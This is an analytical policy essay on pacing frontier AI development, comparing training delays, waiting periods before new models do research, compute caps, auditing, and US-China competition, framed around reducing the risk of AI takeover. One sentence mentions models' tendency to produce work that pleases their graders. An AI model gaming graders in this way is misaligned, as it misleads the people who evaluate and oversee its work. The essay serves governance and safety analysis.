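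Companies could promise now to stop later, but the record so far isn't encouraging. Sanders' letter quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. In a November passage quoted by Lifland, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

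The point about authoritarian states is explicitly about competition. If the same reasoning lay behind the February change, competition was a cause of the weakening of this commitment. Nobody has established that competition was a cause of the Hugging Face break-in or of models' tendency to produce work that pleases their graders.

In 2025, OpenAI promised that if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. In August 2026, it labeled its Astra model critical. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause and still intended to release Astra soon. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those precautions count as strong safeguards. People would have similar arguments during the critical period, but much less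 time to settle them.

Westover thinks a company that slows down today is more believable than one that says it will stop once things become dangerous, because the first company has already given something up. That could matter a great deal in negotiations, where each side has to guess what the other will do.

### Practice and precedent

In August, all of the AI Futures Project's staff wanted to try moderate limits immediately. They argued that an early trial would set a precedent and teach officials and companies how to impose stronger limits later.

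One of their proposals would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results. This is simple in principle, but much safety research also helps make models more capable, and a company might refuse to use its best methods in research that it has to publish. The project suggests starting at about 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish nearly all the code, and auditors would decide which parts could stay secret. If the rule produced useful safety research without speeding up capabilities much, the government could raise the share to 25 percent. Officials would struggle to work out these details in the middle of a critical period.

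Trying out regulation today could reduce the risk of an AI takeover even without delaying AI, because the practice could make regulation during the critical period more likely. In the project's rough worked example, such regulation lowers the chance of a takeover from 75 to 40 percent. A trial that made it 10 percentage points more likely would therefore reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the 3 points that a month's pause at the start of the critical period achieves in Gan's main scenario.

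But if the trial caused a backlash and made later regulation 10 points less likely, it would add 3.5 points of risk. An early limit costs money and prevents no visible disaster, so opponents can call it a waste. Those opponents would have a stronger argument if China caught up during an early pause. Pandemic lockdowns taught governments a lot but may also have left the public less willing to accept another one. A pause in AI research would disturb most people's lives far less than a lockdown did, so the comparison probably overstates the likely backlash. Early limits could also expire, or a new government could repeal them, before they were needed.

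*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The AI Futures Project mentions a similar fallback, in which the government tests ways of verifying how companies use their chips without enforcing any limit. Both approaches give officials some practice with little risk of backlash. But companies have little reason to resist or evade a limit that doesn't exist, so officials would learn less about enforcement, the hardest part of the job.

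A halt at one company might also set a precedent for others. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in August that the situation had become so dangerous that a company should stop even if it had to do so alone, since this would make it easier for others to follow. *The Pacing of the Frontier* didn't argue for stopping alone, but found the case for it more plausible than it had seemed two weeks earlier. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, by contrast, Decker (2026) thinks that if the leaders stopped, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks, because companies can take demanding safety measures only while they have a lead.

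Restarting after a full halt could also be difficult. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on huge investment, which would be hard to revive once investors lost confidence. A pause would then probably become an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction, and so sees this possibility as a strong reason not to pause.

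Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

A rule that reserves 5 percent of compute for safety research won't cause an AI winter, but a ban on new training might, even though companies could still earn money from their existing models. If wolajacy is right about investors, governments should treat a total halt as a decision they may be unable to reverse. Early trials carry much less of this risk and provide much of the same practice.

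### Whether the critical period has already begun

How much early haste matters depends partly on how early it occurs. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff were confident that aggressive pacing should start around the Automated Coder milestone. They disagreed about whether to start immediately, partly because they disagreed about when the milestone would arrive, but they wrote that starting immediately seemed good if the milestone was very near.

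On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Eight days later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a way to move compute out of capabilities research and estimated the effects of starting in January 2027. On December 1, Lifland called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would support resuming development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

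The group could take this position and still hold that slowing down matters most late in development, because a nearer critical period was enough to justify it. Lifland also gave a reason that doesn't depend on when the critical period comes. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead would allow, so it would probably require an international agreement.

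Late 2026 is probably just before the critical period. People still direct the research, and AI agents still need help with many tasks. Hammond wrote in August that a weak form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, had already begun. Amodei, in another passage that Lifland quotes, says AI can't yet build its successors without human involvement but may soon be able to. These views are compatible, but neither gives a clear starting date, and it is arguably already hard to tell whether the critical period has begun.

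If the critical period has already started, any racing now takes place within it. If it starts in 2027, companies will enter it with roughly the methods, security and staff they have today, so haste now does nearly as much harm as haste during the period. A pause by America alone would also set America back most in this case, because its lead would have little time to recover. If the period starts in 2030, companies can replace most of their present methods first, so the case for early restraint depends more on practice and precedent.

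Uncertainty about when the critical period begins narrows the difference in expected harm between early and late haste. If a month of haste does ten times as much harm in the critical period as it does years earlier, and there is a one in three chance that the period has begun or is about to, then a month of haste today does four times as much expected harm as a month known to be years early (1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 = 4). A month of haste in the critical period is then 2.5 times as harmful as a month today, rather than ten times.

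Decker, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, might put the chance close to zero and keep a ratio near ten to one. But even a one-in-ten chance would cut the ratio to about five to one. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

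## How much different restraints would delay dangerous AI

How long a restraint delays dangerous AI depends heavily on what it restricts. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports modeling in which it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His colleagues Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the compute used for capability research would postpone the intelligence explosion by about a year. A tight cap has a larger effect because it slows research, which can continue almost normally during a training delay.

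### From an open letter to a delayed training run

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By one count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's, and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

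The letter asked for the ability to slow down later but took no position on slowing down now, so people who disagreed about the current pace could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it still played down the danger. He argued that the security measures it mentioned would be futile once AI was seriously improving itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools needed to do so. This commits OpenAI to very little, since it doesn't specify how fast is too fast. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, added that the company has said democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress.

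Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers with roughly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His November sequel outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the use of new models to build stronger ones. It would also let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

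Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. Besides delaying the training run, it has started working with embedded evaluators, paused model launches and adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the latest steps less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this encourages its competitors to race too.

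### What each restraint acts on

Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects policymakers to try it anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

The main proposals would restrict the public release of a model, the training run that produces it, which models may do research, or the compute available for research. The table gives the AI Futures Project's central estimates for the last three.

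| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
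| Research compute capped at 15 percent from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

### Blocking a release

If a government blocks only the release of a model, the company can still use it to build the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found a similar weakness in American and European rules in 2025. The rules focused mainly on systems that companies offered to outside users, and their scope was ambiguous enough for some internal systems to escape them.

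A long release block might even speed up research. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for capability research. If it lost all its customers and moved the chips that served them to research, it would have 30 percent more research compute. But the gain might not last, because the company would also lose revenue it needs to buy more chips.

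Blocking a model's release does more to prevent misuse than to slow automated research, because it keeps the model from customers but not from the company's own researchers. To slow that research, a government would have to restrict internal use too. Amodei wants it to have that power, subject to a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees, though he expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather trust the government than let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

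### Delaying a training run

According to the passage in StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic delayed the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights first, and it continued its other research during the delay.

A six-week delay to a training run could set AI research back by only a few days. Suppose the run would have taken three months and, as Chan and colleagues assume, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. After a six-week wait, better methods would let the company finish the same run in about two and a half months, so the model would arrive only three and a half weeks late. Researchers would use the previous model in the meantime. If the new one would have made them 10 percent faster, they would lose about two and a half days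 of progress.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the improvements that build up during such a delay a "software overhang". Progress could jump when training resumes, and a rival could steal the unused methods before then. He therefore wants to slow software progress as well as training runs.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. The AI Futures Project instead measures the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. A delayed launch could cost Anthropic a lot of business but barely change that date.

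But the two arguments partly conflict. If Anthropic's research loses only two or three days, its lead in capability shrinks by about the same amount, so the delay is a much larger commercial sacrifice than a technical one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but correcting for that wouldn't raise the estimate from three days to six weeks.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, even two or three days would overestimate the delay. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for continued racing. Outsiders can't easily settle this without records of how the company used its chips.

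### Making new models wait before they do research

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He calls the wait a "control rod", like the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

annawang (2026) drafts a more exact rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The company would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait might start at 10 days and increase to 90, partly because some problems take longer to appear in stronger models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

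annawang would let training continue during the wait. If it had to stop, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused software improvements would accumulate.

The delay is short because researchers keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose better AI doubles the speed of research every two months. Researchers whose models are always two weeks old would then work about 15 percent more slowly than with the newest ones, so six months of progress would take seven. The extra month is close to the modeled delay of four weeks. If research speed doubled every month instead, the same two-week lag would slow them by 27 percent.

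A fixed wait therefore has the largest effect when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a nine-month wait, sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to be only a small burden.

The delays can exceed the wait because a delayed model produces its successor later, and the successor then has to wait too. Lifland's estimates imply that a 14-day wait would delay white-collar automation by about twice as long. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimates are somewhat higher than Lifland's, probably in part because superintelligence is a later milestone.

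Amodei argued in his first essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his 60-day wait would add only about four months. Lifland recommends a much longer wait, which would get closer to Amodei's goal.

Even the estimates for 60 to 90 days rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use a series of minor upgrades without waiting. annawang's draft reduces this problem by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that accumulated small improvements eventually trigger a new wait.

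### Capping research compute

A cap on research compute restricts experiments, the AI agents that design them and the training of new models. In Larsen and Dean's example, reducing capability research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's total compute would take away more than three quarters of the chips used for that research. The company could use those chips to serve customers or do safety research.

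But the company's total supply of chips keeps growing. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a projection in which compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, 15 percent of the company's compute would equal today's 64 percent after about 17 months. From then on, the company would have at least as many research chips as it would have had 17 months earlier without the cap, and its algorithms would be at least as good. On that projection, a fixed 15 percent cap therefore can't delay AI by more than about 17 months. A delay of one year is plausible, but five years is not possible with a cap at this level.

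Another check on the estimate is how much a loss of compute slows takeoff. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* considers a company that suddenly loses 90% of its research compute. Progress first becomes ten times slower, then partly recovers, because the company reaches each capability level later, with better software that gets more out of each remaining chip.

Let N be the number of times slower takeoff becomes. To progress N times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, the company must have 10/N times as much software efficiency at each capability level. Better software is also harder to improve further. If research effort has fallen by a factor of k, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier growth equation, then

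N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β

For example, if k is 3.6 and β is 1, N is 6. If ideas got harder to find extremely quickly, N would approach 10, because the slower company could gain almost no extra efficiency. If they didn't get harder to find at all, N would equal k.

The post's median estimate is that takeoff would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Larsen and Dean's cap is a smaller cut, by a factor of about 4.3, and the same relationship implies a takeoff about three times slower. ronbodkin reports that the AI Futures Project's median date for top-expert-dominating AI is July 2027. A cap in January 2027 would stretch the remaining six months to about 18, again a delay of roughly a year.

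The AI Futures Project's August proposal was stricter. It would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. By the chip-growth calculation, this could delay dangerous AI by up to two and a half years. But the project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research, which reduces the maximum delay to under two years.

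A cap could also rise over time at a rate that officials control. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable limits like this because nobody can predict exactly when the most dangerous period will start. It recommends limiting the compute that companies use for internal research, and argues that taxes on AI output, bans on new data centers and six-month training pauses are unattractive on their own.

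elifland and romeo (2026), the forum names of Lifland and Dean, weigh up the two stronger restraints in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its benefits later. They consider the choice close enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible.

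### How far off the estimates could be

Lifland describes his numbers as medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. A waiting period with a median estimated delay of two months might therefore delay AI by much more or much less than that.

How long each restraint would delay dangerous AI depends largely on whether AI research is short of chips or good researchers. Caps would cause more delay if it is short of chips, and waiting periods would cause more if new models add a lot of useful research labor. In its model, the AI Futures Project assumes that research during takeoff depends heavily on compute for experiments, and it bases its estimate of how heavily on a poll of AI researchers.

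*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides some support for that assumption. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company will also give them more compute, and that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. In his example, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, Larsen and Dean's cap would cut software progress roughly in half if research labor stayed the same. If the company also had to run fewer AI researchers, progress could fall by more than three quarters.

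Researchers might get around some of the shortage by choosing experiments that use less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett still doubts that caps alone would achieve much. A cap does less if many good ideas need very little compute.

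The delay from each restraint also depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves. ronbodkin's model separates the ability to make an idea work at full scale from the ability to tell whether better test results mean a better AI. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both abilities improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. A short waiting period would delay AI less in the slower case, because each new model would be a smaller improvement on the last. The delay from the cap could come closer to its 17-month limit, because the lost compute would have more time to slow progress.

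The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A one-time cut in the share of compute used for research would delay progress without permanently slowing it. To keep progress slow, governments would have to limit how fast research compute grows.

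### Delay and risk

A restraint that delays AI for longer doesn't necessarily remove more risk. Gan (2026) gives a counterexample in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If a company gets extra compute for safety research by giving its customers less, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in his baseline scenario. If the original chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

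The company could also take the compute from capability research. Safety knowledge would then have more time to accumulate before each capability arrived, but the company would face the danger at each level for longer, and customers would wait longer for better models. Under the limits in Gan's baseline, the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research does only about one percentage point better than taking compute from customers alone.

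As in Gan's earlier model, the result depends on safety research being productive. It shows that no delay can be worth more than some long delays if the company changes how it uses its compute. Because Gan also limits how long any capability can be delayed and how much customers can lose, the result doesn't show that a delay of many years would be useless.

In their example of a slower company, Larsen and Dean give most of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. The share for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. A government that cared mainly about safety knowledge might prefer a different split, even if capabilities arrived on the same date.

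The same problem arises in judging Anthropic's delay. In Gan's earlier scenario, pausing for a month at the start of the critical period lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, so a three-day pause would lower it by about 0.3 points. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work. If that work prevents a theft or catches a serious flaw, the delay will do far more good than three days of slower progress would.

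Delay alone may also fail to prevent an AI takeover. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough, and want governments to use the time to establish a more durable agreement.

### Checking that companies comply

To enforce a compute cap, auditors need to know what every chip is doing. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job along with who ran it, what data it used and how many chip-hours it took. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. Every two weeks, a company might publish the totals after an outside auditor had checked them. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that weren't classified as capability research.

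Safety research is difficult to separate from capability research because it often makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety work, but it also means the cap restricts some valuable safety research.

Waiting periods raise a similar problem. An auditor might see that a company was using a new model but not know whether the company was serving a customer, testing the model for flaws or using it to design the next one. A company could also buy research from a customer that had used the new model, or use a competitor's model that was already on the market. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, partly to stop them from doing research through their customers.

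Every restraint short of switching off the chips is vulnerable to hidden compute. Lifland notes that a company could follow the rule on the chips auditors can see and break it on others. He therefore considers verified records necessary even for rules that aren't about compute, such as a waiting period. IFP recommends testing verification technology in a data center whose activity outsiders could fully check.

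Larsen and Dean concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent for capability research. That would reduce the longest possible delay in the chip-growth calculation from 17 months to 13.

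Companies might mislead auditors even if their executives don't lie, since managers could classify borderline work in whichever way kept research moving. Larsen and Dean want the disclosures to carry legal liability, perhaps as part of companies' financial reports. Executives would then have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

### Who would bear the cost

If every company had to keep research below the same share of its compute, the largest would still have the most research chips. The leaders would keep most of their advantage, even if they were reckless. A fixed limit on the number of research chips would instead restrict the largest companies most and let smaller ones catch up.

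The AI Futures Project likes percentage limits partly because a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes. Risk assessments leave more room for favoritism, although they let a government distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A release block would hurt companies that depend on AI sales more than those with other profitable businesses.

If one company alone waits before using its model for research but sells the model in the meantime, a competitor could use it for research first. An industry-wide rule would prevent this only if it covered companies' use of competitors' models as well as their own.

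An American cap would help China unless Chinese companies also slowed down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America can accept this disadvantage because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Chips that aren't doing capability research can still run AI workers throughout the economy and, if necessary, for the military. The compute advantage becomes more valuable as those workers improve.

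Suppose both countries would otherwise spend 64 percent of their compute on capability research. If only America cut its share to 15 percent, its research compute would fall from nine times China's to about twice China's. America would still lead in total, but its companies don't pool their chips. If three American companies split that compute equally and China put all of its research compute into one project, each American company would have only about 70 percent as much as the Chinese project.

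Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail while America slows down. If China gained access to many more chips, a cap that had seemed to keep America ahead could put its research behind China's. America could loosen the cap, but only if it noticed the change in time.
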